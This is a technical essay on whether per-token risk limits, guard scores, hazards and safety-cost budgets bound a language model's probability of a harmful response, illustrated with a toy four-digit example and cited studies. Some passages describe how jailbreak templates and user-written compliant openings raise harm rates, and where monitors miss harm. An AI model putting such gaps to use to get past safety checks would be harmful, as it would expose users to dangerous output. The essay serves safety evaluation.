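# Do token-level risk limits bound the probability of a harmful response from a language model?

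## What a token-level limit controls and what has to be bounded

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Many safety methods also work token by token. A token-level risk limit caps some measure of danger at every step. The software around the model computes a number for each token and, when the number is too high, stops the response or changes the odds of the next token. Developers use limits like this mostly because chat products show text to the user as the model produces it. A check on the finished response comes after the user has already read it, and holding the text back until the check finishes makes the product slow.

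People who worry about harm mostly care about finished responses. They want to know how likely the model is to respond to a given request with working instructions for a weapon or somebody's password. Whether limiting the risk at each token bounds that probability depends on what "risk" means, and researchers use the word for at least five different token-level quantities.

### How a response gets its probability

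At each step the model takes the prefix, meaning the prompt together with the tokens generated so far, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the prefix and repeats, until the model produces an end marker or the response reaches a maximum length, the horizon $T$. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_1,\dots,y_T$ for the tokens of the response $y$, and $\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$ for the probability of token $y_t$ after the prefix $(x,y_{<t})$. By the chain rule of probability, the chance of one particular complete response is the product of its steps:

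$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

A language model's possible responses to a prompt form a tree. The prompt is the root, every node is a prefix, every branch is a possible next token with its probability, and every leaf is a complete response. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) treats generation as a random walk through this tree, from prefix to prefix. With a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, the tree has far too many leaves to list.

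The branch probabilities also depend on settings outside the model's weights. Temperature flattens or sharpens the distribution, and a top-K rule discards all but the K most probable tokens. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) sampled responses to one fixed prompt and found no harmful ones at temperature 0.7 and four at temperature 1.0. So in a statement about probability, "the model" has to mean the weights together with the sampling settings.

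In a toy example, a model's whole response is four digits, and the response is harmful only if the digits match a secret code, say 7309. If the model draws each digit uniformly and independently, the probability of a harmful response is $0.1^4$, or 0.01%. No digit is harmful alone, so a scorer that evaluates each token in isolation outputs zero at every step, even when the response is the code, and a limit on its scores never triggers.

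Now suppose the model has memorised the code and writes each correct digit with probability 0.9, as long as the digits before it are correct. The chance of a harmful response becomes $0.9^4$, about 66%, while the isolated scores are all still zero.

### The probability to bound, and what it leaves open

Let $H$ stand for the event that the complete response is harmful. For a given prompt its probability is the total weight of the harmful leaves:

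$$P(H\mid x)=\sum_{y\ \text{harmful}}\pi(y\mid x).$$

Anyone who states a value or a bound for $P(H)$ has to say what counts as harmful, who or what judges whether a response is harmful, how long the response can be, and what the probability is taken over.

The mathematics depends on how harm is defined. Nazeri and colleagues require that a harmful text stay harmful whatever follows it, so they can identify the token at which a response became harmful. This definition fits a leaked password well. It fits less well when later text can remove the harm, as when a response states a dangerous falsehood and then refutes it. In several of their experiments, harm is defined by a short word list, so a response counts as harmful if it contains the name of one of three acids, even in a warning.

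Applying a definition of harm requires a judge, which can be a person, a classifier or another language model that labels each complete response. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used a judge with five possible scores between 0 and 1 and counted a response as harmful if it scored 0.75 or higher. Such a procedure estimates the probability that the judge labels a response harmful, which differs from $P(H)$ by the judge's errors. Kapoor and colleagues likewise say that their figures hold only for the versions of the judge models they used.

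The horizon matters because a response can be harmless after eight tokens and dangerous after two hundred. Kapoor and colleagues search for attacks using trees eight tokens deep, while Nazeri and colleagues let responses run to 128 tokens. In the toy example, $P(H)$ is zero when the horizon is three digits. If the uniform model can instead write a thousand digits, and a response is harmful when the code appears anywhere in it, $P(H)$ rises to about 9.5%.

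Readers are most likely to misread published numbers by mistaking what the probability is taken over. For one fixed prompt, all the randomness comes from sampling. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests when it took the most probable token at each step. When they drew 10,000 samples per request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful response. Both figures are shares of requests, not values of $P(H)$. A request with a $P(H)$ of only 0.01%, like the toy model's, has a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful response in 10,000 samples.

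A low average $P(H)$ over many prompts does not rule out a high $P(H)$ on one of them. Suppose the toy model recites the code with certainty on one prompt in a thousand and draws uniformly on the rest. The average $P(H)$ is 0.11%, but on the bad prompt it is 100%. Real models vary this much even between wordings of the same request, so a bound established for one wording does not cover another. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 of the requests, with no jailbreak tricks, much as different users might word the same question. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated $P(H)$ for Llama-3.1-8B was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the worst paraphrase.

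The worst prompt is the relevant one when somebody is looking for it. Nobody can search all prompts, so Kapoor and colleagues define the quantity relative to an effort: the largest $P(H\mid x)$ among the prompts an attacker has tried within a budget of $q$ queries,

$$\max_{x\in\{x^{(0)},\dots,x^{(q)}\}}P(H\mid x).$$

Researchers tested four models that refused all of 100 harmful requests when the software always took the most probable token. The estimated probability of harm on those requests ranged from 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.211 for Mistral-7B. When they wrapped the requests in 18 standard jailbreak templates and kept the worst, the range rose to 0.144–0.907. Their method drops improbable branches of the tree of possible responses, so the estimates exclude any harmful responses in those branches.

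The chance of at least one harmful response also grows with the number of queries. Angell and colleagues give the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm. The expected number of harmful responses is then one a day, and the chance of at least one in a day is about 63%.

### What researchers mean by token risk

The most common quantity is a *score for the text so far*, an estimate of the probability that the text up to the present token is already unsafe:

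$$s_t=P_\theta(\text{unsafe}\mid x,y_{\le t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters of a classifier. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, describe a guard of this kind, which flags a response when one token's score reaches 0.975 or two scores in a row reach 0.70. *PGuard* (2026) uses the phrase "per-token risk" for much the same thing, a set of category probabilities for the text through token $t$. The probability here expresses a classifier's uncertainty about a text that already exists. It involves no draw from the model, and it is silent about what comes next.

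Training labels for such scores can depend on text that comes after the token. To label every token, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, had a language model pick out the harmful sentences, then marked every noun, verb, adjective or other content word in them as harmful. In the toy example, this method would label the prefix 730 harmful when a 9 follows and harmless when an 8 follows, even though the scorer's input at that point is the same in both cases.

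The *per-token hazard* is the probability, given a prefix that is not yet harmful, that the next token makes it harmful:

$$h_t=\sum_{v:\ (y_{<t},v)\ \text{harmful}}\pi(v\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

This one does concern the model's next draw. In *TRACE*, Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026) train a detector whose output at each token they call a hazard, and they accumulate these outputs into a running risk. Their training data has only one label per response, so training rewards the detector for getting the total right, however it spreads that total over the tokens. *TRACE* warns that the running risk may not cross a threshold at the point where the harm begins. The detector's outputs may therefore not be hazards in the formula's sense.

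The *forecast risk* is the probability, given the prefix, that the finished response will be harmful if generation continues in a stated way $q$:

$$V_t=P_q(H\mid x,y_{\le t}).$$

*Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a response that begins "To build a bomb, first you must". The text contains nothing usable yet, so a detector that checks only for harm already present may pass it. The forecast probability that the full response will be harmful is still high if most continuations are harmful.

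The definition includes the continuation policy $q$, which need not be the model in use. Kavumba and colleagues sample 16 training continuations at temperature 0.7, four from each of four models in two families. *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) also samples 16, but continues from the state of the model that wrote the prefix, at temperature 1.0 and for up to 512 tokens. With 16 yes-or-no labels, the estimate can only move in steps of about 6 percentage points. A prefix with a true forecast of 1% has an 85% chance of getting an estimate of zero.

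A *safety cost* is a non-negative number that a cost model assigns to each token in its context:

$$c_t=c(x,y_{<t},y_t)\ge 0.$$

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, start from a budget $d$ for the expected total cost, then impose the stricter condition that the running total stay within $d$ at every step. The cost is in whatever unit the cost model produces, so a cost of 0.25 does not mean a 25% probability unless someone has shown that it does.

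Lastly there is *divergence from a reference model*, which measures how far the deployed model's next-token distribution departs from that of a model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ that people take to be safer:

$$D_t=\sum_v \pi(v\mid x,y_{<t})\,\ln\frac{\pi(v\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

This is the KL divergence, measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) uses it to limit the copying of copyrighted text. The reference is a model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed material, and the method caps the divergence from it at each step and over the whole sequence, for every input. The formula does not define harm, so a large divergence may be harmless, and a divergence of zero means only that the model is as safe as its reference.

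*Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses "risk" to mean both rare harmful responses and drift away from the reference model, and its method addresses the two together.

The toy example shows how much the quantities differ. The table follows a run in which the uniform model happens to write the code. The scorer and the forecaster both know the code and make no errors.

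| Digits so far | Score for the latest digit in isolation | Score for the text so far | Hazard of the next digit | Forecast risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 73 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 730 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 7309 | 0 | 1 | – | 1 |

With a cap of 5% on each column, the isolated score never reaches the cap. The score for the text so far reaches it once the model has produced the whole code, which is too late if the user sees each digit as it appears. Hazard and forecast risk both reach it at 730, one digit before the code is complete. A tighter cap of 0.5% on forecast risk stops the model at 73, which also blocks the 99 harmless strings that begin with those digits. Divergence from a uniform reference is zero in every row because the model and the reference are identical, but $P(H)$ is still 0.01%. For the model that memorised the code,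 the divergence is about 1.76 nats at each matching prefix.

### Value-at-risk and CVaR

Some limits cap the bad tail of a distribution of costs, because an average can hide rare and severe outcomes. Let $C$ be the total cost of a response and $\varepsilon$ a small fraction such as 5%. Value-at-risk (VaR) is the smallest cost that at least $1-\varepsilon$ of responses stay at or below:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\varepsilon(C)=\inf\{v:\ P(C\le v)\ge 1-\varepsilon\}.$$

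Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level $\varepsilon$ is the average cost in the worst $\varepsilon$ fraction of outcomes. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) defines it as an average of quantiles, and *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026) as the result of a minimisation:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(C)=\min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta+\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\,E\big[\max(C-\eta,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

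Both papers index the measure by the confidence level $\beta=1-\varepsilon$, so a "CVaR at 0.95" there is a CVaR at 5% here.

Suppose 100 responses are equally likely, and 90 have a cost of 0, 8 have a cost of 1 and 2 have a cost of 10. The mean cost is 0.28. The 5% VaR is 1, because 98 responses have a cost of 1 or less but only 90 have a cost of 0. The five worst responses are the two with a cost of 10 and three with a cost of 1, so the 5% CVaR is $(10+10+1+1+1)/5=4.6$. If the two highest costs rise from 10 to 1,000, the VaR stays at 1 but the CVaR rises to 400.6.

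*SHARP* (2026), a method for comparing models by their social harms, defines CVaR as the mean of all costs at or above the VaR. This is correct for continuous costs but not for costs like those in the example, where the formula averages all ten responses that cost 1 or more and gives 2.8 instead of 4.6. The error can be proportionally much larger when the cost is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. In the uniform toy model, the 5% VaR is zero and the 5% CVaR is 0.002, because one of the worst 500 strings is harmful. The formula gives 0.0001 because it averages over every response.

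*SHARP* also measures the tail over prompts, using CVaR to describe the worst 5% of prompts in a test set. Zhang and colleagues apply a tail measure at each token, over the possible continuations from that point. CVaR at the same percentage can therefore refer to quite different populations.

### What to ask of a claimed limit

Suppose a vendor says that token risk in its product never exceeds 1%. A buyer needs to know what "token risk" measures. If it is a score for isolated tokens, the model that memorised the code meets the 1% limit even though its $P(H)$ is 66%.

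If the token-level risk is a forecast, the buyer should ask which continuation policy it was calculated for. At the prefix 730, the forecast risk is 10% if the model goes on drawing uniformly, 90% if it has memorised the code, and zero if the system is certain to stop there. Changing the model or the temperature can therefore invalidate the forecast.

What a limit guarantees also depends on which prefixes it covers. Averaged over all the responses of the uniform model, the hazard at the fourth digit is 0.01%, far below 1%, but at the prefix 730 it is 10%. A limit that holds on average over ordinary traffic may therefore fail at the few prefixes where the harm occurs, which are the ones an attacker tries to reach.

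A statement about the whole response also requires a rule for combining the step values. Hazards, costs and divergences accumulate differently, so a rule that is sound for one can be wrong for another. Scores for the text so far cannot be meaningfully summed, because each score covers all the text before it and the sum would count the same sentence again with every new token.

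## Adding per-token probabilities over the length of a response

The per-token hazard is the chance that the next token makes a still-harmless text harmful. Of these quantities, it is the easiest to convert into an upper bound on $P(H)$, which holds if the hazard stays below some limit after every harmless prefix. The bound rises with the length of the response, and at ordinary lengths the limit must be very low for the bound to be useful.

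### The bound and its proof

Fix a prompt, and suppose that $h_t\le\varepsilon$ after every prefix that is not yet harmful. Let $S_t$ be the event that the text has not been harmful at any point up to token $t$. After any particular harmless prefix, the next token keeps the text harmless with probability $1-h_t$. Averaging over the prefixes the model might have written gives

$$P(S_t)=E\big[\mathbf 1\{S_{t-1}\}\,(1-h_t)\big]\ \ge\ (1-\varepsilon)\,P(S_{t-1}),$$

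where $\mathbf 1\{S_{t-1}\}$ is 1 if the text is still harmless after $t-1$ tokens and 0 otherwise. Before the first token $P(S_0)=1$, so after $T$ steps $P(S_T)\ge(1-\varepsilon)^T$. A finished response can be harmful only if the text turned harmful at some token. Hence

$$P(H)\ \le\ 1-(1-\varepsilon)^T\ \le\ T\varepsilon .$$

The last step uses Bernoulli's inequality, $(1-\varepsilon)^T\ge 1-T\varepsilon$. The bound still holds if a response ends early, because the hazard is zero after the end marker.

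The bound multiplies probabilities but does not require the tokens to be independent, because the limit applies after each prefix separately and so already covers any effect of earlier tokens on later ones. The bound still holds if later text can undo harm, but it then limits the probability that the text is harmful at some point, which may be well above $P(H)$. If harm is permanent and the hazard equals $\varepsilon$ after every harmless prefix, $P(H)$ is exactly $1-(1-\varepsilon)^T$, so no better bound follows from the same premise.

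A hazard limit of 0.1% per token allows a $P(H)$ of up to 39% at 500 tokens and 63% at 1,000. The simpler formula $T\varepsilon$ gives 50% and 100%. The two formulas nearly agree when $T\varepsilon$ is small, which is the range a designer wants.

| Horizon (tokens) | Ceiling on $P(H)$ if $\varepsilon$ = 0.1% | Ceiling on $P(H)$ if $\varepsilon$ = 0.001% | Largest $\varepsilon$ for a 1% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
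| 128 | 12% | 0.13% | 0.0079% |
| 500 | 39% | 0.50% | 0.0020% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.0% | 0.0010% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 9.5% | 0.0001% |

To cap the probability of a harmful response at one in a million over 1,000 tokens, the hazard limit has to be about one in a billion per token. These figures are only ceilings, so a model can stay within the 0.1% limit and never produce a harmful response.

Control engineers have faced the same problem with robots and vehicles. *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificate for Long-term Safety* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2021) considers controllers that limit risk only over the next instant. Under random disturbances, the system always has some small chance of leaving the safe region, and these chances can accumulate over time until it is unlikely to stay safe. The paper proposes constraining the long-term probability directly, much as a limit on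 forecast risk would for a language model.

### Limits that hold only on average

Few developers can check the hazard after every prefix. They usually have an average hazard or a set of prefixes that passed a test.

Some averages are good enough. Only one token can be the first to make the text harmful, so these events exclude one another and their probabilities add up exactly. With permanent harm,

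$$P(H)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}E\big[\mathbf 1\{S_{t-1}\}\,h_t\big].$$

The product form also holds if the mean hazard at each position, taken over the model's own still-harmless prefixes, is at most $\varepsilon$, because the proof uses only this condition. The mean must be for the same model, settings and prompt as the bound. A mean over ordinary traffic bounds only the average $P(H)$ over that traffic.

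Putting the average hazard across positions into the product formula can underestimate the probability of a harmful response. Suppose one token in a 1,000-token response has a hazard of 100% and the others have none. The mean hazard is 0.1%, for which the product formula gives 63%, but a harmful response is certain. When the hazards depend only on position, spreading a given total equally across tokens gives the lowest possible $P(H)$, by the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. Using the mean therefore gives a lower bound on $P(H)$, which people may well report as an upper bound.

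For tested prefixes the gap has a size. Let $\delta$ be the probability that a response passes through a still-harmless prefix where the hazard exceeds $\varepsilon$. Then

$$P(H)\ \le\ \delta+1-(1-\varepsilon)^T .$$

Suppose software stops the model at the first such prefix. The original bound holds for the stopped model, and stopping changes the outcome of at most a fraction $\delta$ of the responses. We can therefore conclude little from a clean test until we have also bounded $\delta$.

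In the toy example, the uniform model has a non-zero hazard at only one prefix, 730, and reaches it in 0.1% of responses. A tester who samples 1,000 three-digit prefixes from the model has a 37% chance of never seeing 730, in which case they would report a hazard of zero everywhere. With $\varepsilon=0$ and $\delta=0.1\%$, the formula gives a correct ceiling of 0.1%. If a user can make the model start from 730, $\delta$ is 100% and the formula no longer gives a useful ceiling.

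### Dividing a total risk among the tokens

The limit need not be the same at every token. If $\varepsilon_t$ is the limit at position $t$, the same proof gives

$$P(H)\ \le\ 1-\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-\varepsilon_t)\ \le\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t ,$$

so a designer who accepts a total risk of $\Delta$ can divide it among the tokens in any way that adds up to $\Delta$.

In control theory, a *joint chance constraint* requires a system to satisfy all its safety conditions over the whole time horizon with probability at least $1-\Delta$. An *individual chance constraint* covers a single condition at a single time. People care about the joint constraint, but checking it usually means computing an integral over many variables. Engineers therefore replace it with individual constraints and add up their risks. Boole's inequality justifies this: the probability that at least one of several events happens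 is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are independent.

*Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) calls the division of the total risk *risk allocation* and explains it with a racing car. The driver wants the fastest route with less than a 0.1% chance of hitting a wall. An equal safety margin along the whole track wastes risk on the straights, where driving close to the wall saves no time, so a good driver keeps a wide margin there and takes the risk at the corner. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (Barbosa and Löfberg, 2026) similarly criticises shares fixed in advance, because the vehicle uses the same allocation whether the forbidden region is far away or right beside it. Its method lets the optimiser choose the shares as the situation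 changes.

How much the sum overstates the risk depends on how the violations overlap. Ono and colleagues work out the extremes. The sum is exact if no two violations can happen together, and the true risk is only $\Delta/N$ if all $N$ constraints are the same. If the violations are independent and the sum is 1%, the true risk is a little over 0.99%. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019), an overview of such methods, also attributes the excess to correlated constraints and badly chosen shares.

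Adding over tokens does not itself loosen the bound, because only one token can be the first to do harm. The bound is loose because it uses the worst hazard at each position instead of the typical one. In the toy example, a uniform limit must be at least 10%, the hazard after 730, to leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Over four digits, a 10% limit gives a ceiling of 34%, while the true $P(H)$ is 0.01%. Setting the first three limits to zero, which is correct because no three-digit prefix is harmful, lowers the ceiling to 10%. Better allocation cannot lower it further, because a model that always writes 730 and then a random digit obeys the same limits and has a $P(H)$ of 10%. A tighter bound requires information about how often the model reaches 730.

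The scorer that evaluates digits in isolation has the opposite problem. It gives each of the four digits a score of zero, so the product formula gives an upper bound of zero on $P(H)$. That bound is false for the uniform model and badly false for the model that memorised the code, whose $P(H)$ is 66%. The arithmetic is correct, but the formula requires hazards as inputs, and these scores are not hazards.

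If a 1,000-token response has a total limit of 1%, equal shares are 0.001% per token. A designer who expects trouble mainly in a block of code about 100 tokens long could allow 0.009% per token there and 0.0001% per token elsewhere, which adds up to 0.99%. The shares can also depend on the text so far. Software could raise the share when a code block opens, as long as it sets each share before the model draws the token and the total stays within $\Delta$ for every possible response.

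### What TRACE accumulates

Computing a true hazard means deciding, for every possible next token, whether it would make the text harmful. Nobody does this for open-ended harm. TRACE, the October 2026 detector by Garg and colleagues, learns a substitute. At each token a recurrent network reads the language model's internal activations and outputs a number $q_i$ between 0 and 1. The running risk is

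$$R_t=1-\prod_{i=1}^{t}(1-q_i),$$

the same expression as the bound above, with the learned values in place of the limits. The software can stop the response when $R_t$ crosses a threshold. As a detector this works fairly well. On a public test set of responses from the model Qwen3-8B, the running risk crossed 0.5 in 251 of 284 harmful responses and 65 of 1,441 safe ones.

Training does not establish that $q_i$ is a hazard, because the training loss depends only on the final value $R_T$. For a harmful response of four tokens, the values (0.9, 0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0, 0.9) and (0.44, 0.44, 0.44, 0.44) all give a total of about 0.9, and patterns with the same total have the same loss. The network learns whichever pattern is easiest to pick up from the activations. It might put most of the risk on an early token that reveals the topic, long before the text contains anything usable.

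Labeling where harm begins would not completely fix this. After 730, the uniform model has a 10% hazard whichever digit it draws next, so the true hazards add up to 10% both on 7309, which is harmful, and on 7308, which is not. Garg and colleagues train towards a total of 1 on the first and 0 on the second. A network can reach these totals because it computes $q_4$ after reading the fourth digit, whereas the hazard is the probability of harm before the model draws that digit. The total $R_T$ is therefore a classifier's score for text already generated, and a cap on $q_i$ implies no bound on $P(H)$ for the prompt.

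The total is not a plain probability of harm either. In the training data from the same source as this test set, a third of the Qwen responses are harmful, and the loss gives each of them twice the weight of a safe one. A network that minimised this loss exactly would therefore output 0.5 for a text that looks equally typical of both classes. In the test set, 16% of the responses are harmful, so such a text would be harmful about 16% of the time.

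The starting values give longer responses a higher running risk. Before training, each $q_i$ is a common baseline, moved up or down according to how closely the token's activation pattern is associated with harmful responses. The developers choose the baseline so that a response of average length ends with a running risk equal to the share of harmful responses in the data. If that share were a third and the average length 400 tokens, the baseline would be near 0.1%, and the baseline alone would give a 2,048-token response a running risk of 87%. Training has to lower the values on long safe responses, and it may not fully succeed. On one of the two benchmarks, most of the false alarms fell in the longest fifth of the safe responses, although a rival detector that does not multiply per-token probabilities showed the same pattern.

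### Why the first tokens matter more

A uniform limit applies equally to token 3 and token 300, but researchers have noticed that safety training changes a model's next-token probabilities mostly in the first few tokens of a response. After that, the trained model behaves much like its base model. Two analyses from 2026 offer possible explanations.

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, starts from the forecast risk $V_t$, the probability after $t$ tokens that the finished response will be harmful if the model carries on by itself. Each new token moves the forecast up or down, and the expected move is zero. The average squared move at position $t$ is what Young calls the *harm information*:

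$$I_t=E\big[(V_t-V_{t-1})^2\big],\qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T}I_t=P(H)\,\big(1-P(H)\big).$$

The second equation holds when harm is binary, and it means that the $I_t$ divide the total uncertainty about harm among the positions. Young then proves that the training signal at position $t$ equals the covariance, over the possible choices of that token, between $V_t$ and the gradient of the token's log-probability. If no choice of token would change the forecast, the covariance is zero and the model learns nothing at that position about avoiding harm. When the first $k$ tokens determine whether the response is harmful, the covariance is zero at every later position. Young calls the smallest such $k$ the *harm horizon*. If the weight on safety is small, and under some simplifying assumptions about the model, the divergence from the base model at each position is at most on the order of $I_t$.

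In the toy example, the profile depends heavily on the model. For the uniform model, 90% of the harm information is at the fourth digit and 0.09% at the first. For the model that memorised the code, the first digit carries 21% and the fourth 29%, because a wrong first digit rules out a harmful response that was otherwise likely. The hazard is zero before the fourth digit in both models, so a token can help determine whether a response becomes harmful well before the position where it does.

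In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) give a different explanation for why safety training mostly affects early tokens. Once a refusal has begun, the base model can already finish it, so there is little left to learn from the later words. If the model already gives the next token a probability above $1-a$, the gradient of its next-token distribution is at most $C\sqrt{2a}$, where $C$ bounds the gradient of the model's raw outputs. They checked the premise on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first positions for both kinds of response. But they describe levels around 0.5 as already high for open-ended text, and at $a=0.5$ the bound is just $C$, which restricts nothing, so the measurements support the general idea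 better than they support the theorem. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) had offered a simpler reason, that early tokens influence every later prediction and so receive training signal from many terms of the loss.

Divergence does not peak early in every model. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model trained to assess a request before committing to a decision. That model's divergence from the unaligned model spreads over the assessment, peaks around the token that states the decision and then fades. Setting limits by position therefore requires measuring how the particular model's divergence varies across positions.

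An opening such as "Sure, here is how" contains no harm, so its hazard is zero and a uniform hazard limit does not affect whether the model complies or refuses. The limit only constrains later text, where safety training may have changed little. Suppose a model refuses a request 99% of the time, and that after a compliant opening each of the next 500 tokens has a hazard of 1%. Compliant responses then become harmful 99% of the time, and $P(H)$ is about 1%. Just after the opening, the mean hazard over all responses is 0.01%, and the product formula gives a ceiling of 4.9%, which is correct as long as the model writes its own openings. But some interfaces let a user write the first words of the response, and if the user writes a compliant opening, $P(H)$ is 99%.

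A test of only the model's default behavior will mostly produce refusals, so the measured hazards will be very low. Young recommends measuring, at several positions inside harmful text, how likely the model is to return to refusing. The same prefixes are the ones to use for checking a hazard limit. Young also warns that a lack of training signal at late tokens doesn't necessarily make them dangerous, because the base model may already have been safe there.

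### Do errors compound as $(1-e)^n$?

The same product appears in a popular argument about accuracy. If a language model gets each token wrong with probability $e$, an answer of $n$ tokens is entirely correct with probability $(1-e)^n$, so long answers will almost certainly contain an error. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) attributes this argument to Yann LeCun and to Dziri and colleagues, and gives the usual example of a 1% error rate, at which 100 tokens are all correct only 37% of the time. The argument uses a single typical error rate to predict accuracy. Evidence against that prediction does not refute the hazard bound, because $\varepsilon$ is a maximum over all harmless prefixes and the formula gives only an upper bound.

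The paper rejects the prediction because long outputs from real models do hold together. Its explanation is that errors concentrate on a few key tokens. With $k$ key tokens among $n$,

$$P(\text{correct})\approx(1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}.$$

Concentrating the errors in a few tokens does not help by itself, though. If ten key tokens in a 100-token answer each have a 10% error rate and the other 90 have none, the average is still 1%, and the chance of a correct answer is 35%, slightly lower than with a uniform 1% rate. The reply works only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the answer. If a 1,000-token answer still has only ten, the chance remains 35%, whereas a uniform 1% rate gives $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.004%. Similarly, if a response could turn dangerous at only a few tokens, limits that are non-zero only at those tokens would give a much lower ceiling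 on the probability of harm than a uniform limit.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* also points out that models often correct themselves partway through. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) still predicts that errors compound, because each one corrupts the prefix for the tokens after it. But it counts an output as acceptable if it lies within a set distance of the right answer, so an output with a few errors can still be acceptable. Both points matter for essays and proofs, but they help little when the harm is a leaked password, because the password needs to appear only once and later text can't undo the leak.

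There is also evidence that the prediction can be too optimistic. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) gave models repetitive tasks with one right output and found that accuracy dropped sharply beyond a certain length, typically between 10 and 300. The paper models errors at different positions as coupled, so that small errors spread, but acknowledges that its couplings run in both directions while text is written in only one. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) suggests that a model that has produced a wrong digit may continue as if its task were to produce wrong digits.

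Formulas for this are still guesswork. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) approximates the failure probability at step $t$ as $\bar q\,(1+c)^{t-1}$, where $\bar q$ is the failure rate after an error-free prefix and $c$ is the effect of earlier errors. With $\bar q=0.1\%$ and $c=1\%$, the rate would reach 14% by step 500, but the paper offers the formula as an intuition and does not fit either number to data. *Rethinking External Slow-Thinking* (2025) derives an exponential decline in correct reasoning from an error curve that it assumes for convenience.

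If a single error counts as failure, whatever happens after the first one is irrelevant. Harm is different because a prefix can contain a mistake, or a promise to comply, without being harmful yet, and still raise the hazard of everything that follows. The bound allows for this only if the choice of $\varepsilon$ took into account the hazard after such prefixes. A rate measured on short, clean outputs can be far too low after such prefixes.

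## Keeping a running budget of safety cost

A budget $d$ limits the sum of the non-negative safety costs $c_t$ over the whole response. One mildly worrying sentence uses up part of the budget, and after several, the software has to steer the model elsewhere or stop it. We can't infer anything about $P(H)$ from the budget until we know the total safety cost of harmful responses.

### Two limits on the total

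Researchers usually write this problem as a *constrained Markov decision process*, a standard model of sequential decisions with one cost to minimise and another to keep within a limit. For text, Ji and colleagues treat the prefix as the state and the next token as the action. Appending a token determines the next prefix, so only the choice of token is random. The cost to minimise is the *task cost*, the negative of a helpfulness score given once, when the response ends. The safety cost accumulates as tokens are added, so the software can react before the response ends.

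Let $C=\sum_t c_t$ be the total safety cost of a response. The usual constraint limits its mean:

$$E[C]\le d.$$

A stricter constraint applies to every path through the tree of possible responses:

$$C\le d\quad\text{for every response the system can produce.}$$

Suppose 95% of responses have a safety cost of 0 and 5% have a safety cost of 1. The mean cost is 0.05, so the model satisfies the first constraint with $d=0.05$, but it violates the second for any budget below 1. A limit on the CVaR of the total cost falls between the two in strictness.

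With non-negative costs, keeping the running total within $d$ at every step is equivalent to keeping the final total within $d$ on every path. This is stronger than a limit on the mean, which can be satisfied while some paths go far over. Ji and colleagues at first describe the two constraints as equivalent, but later correctly call the every-path constraint stronger.

### What the limits imply about harm

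Take the limit on the mean first, and suppose that every harmful response costs at least $c$. Since no response has a negative cost, $C\ge c\,\mathbf 1\{H\}$, where $\mathbf 1\{H\}$ is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. Taking the mean of both sides gives

$$c\,P(H)\le E[C]\le d,\qquad\text{so}\qquad P(H)\le \frac{d}{c}.$$

This is Markov's inequality. With $d=0.05$ and $c=1$, the probability of a harmful response is at most 5%. For the model in the example above, it is exactly 5% if the costly responses are the harmful ones.

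Optimisation can push a model's rate of harmful responses up to the limit. If the reward model scores the harmful response higher than any harmless one, the best policy under this constraint gives the harmful response 5% of the time.

The every-path constraint keeps the safety cost of every response the system can produce at or below $d$. If every harmful response has a safety cost above $d$, the system cannot produce one, so $P(H)=0$. Temperature and wording make no difference as long as the software enforces the budget on each response and every harmful response still exceeds it.

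Real cost models will charge too little for some harmful responses. The bounds then need an extra term for the harm that the cost model misses:

$$P(H)\le \frac{d}{c}+P(H\text{ and }C<c)\quad\text{for the mean,}$$

$$P(H)=P(H\text{ and }C\le d)\quad\text{for every path.}$$

Under the every-path constraint, the only harm that remains is harm assigned a low safety cost, and the budget doesn't measure how much of it there is.

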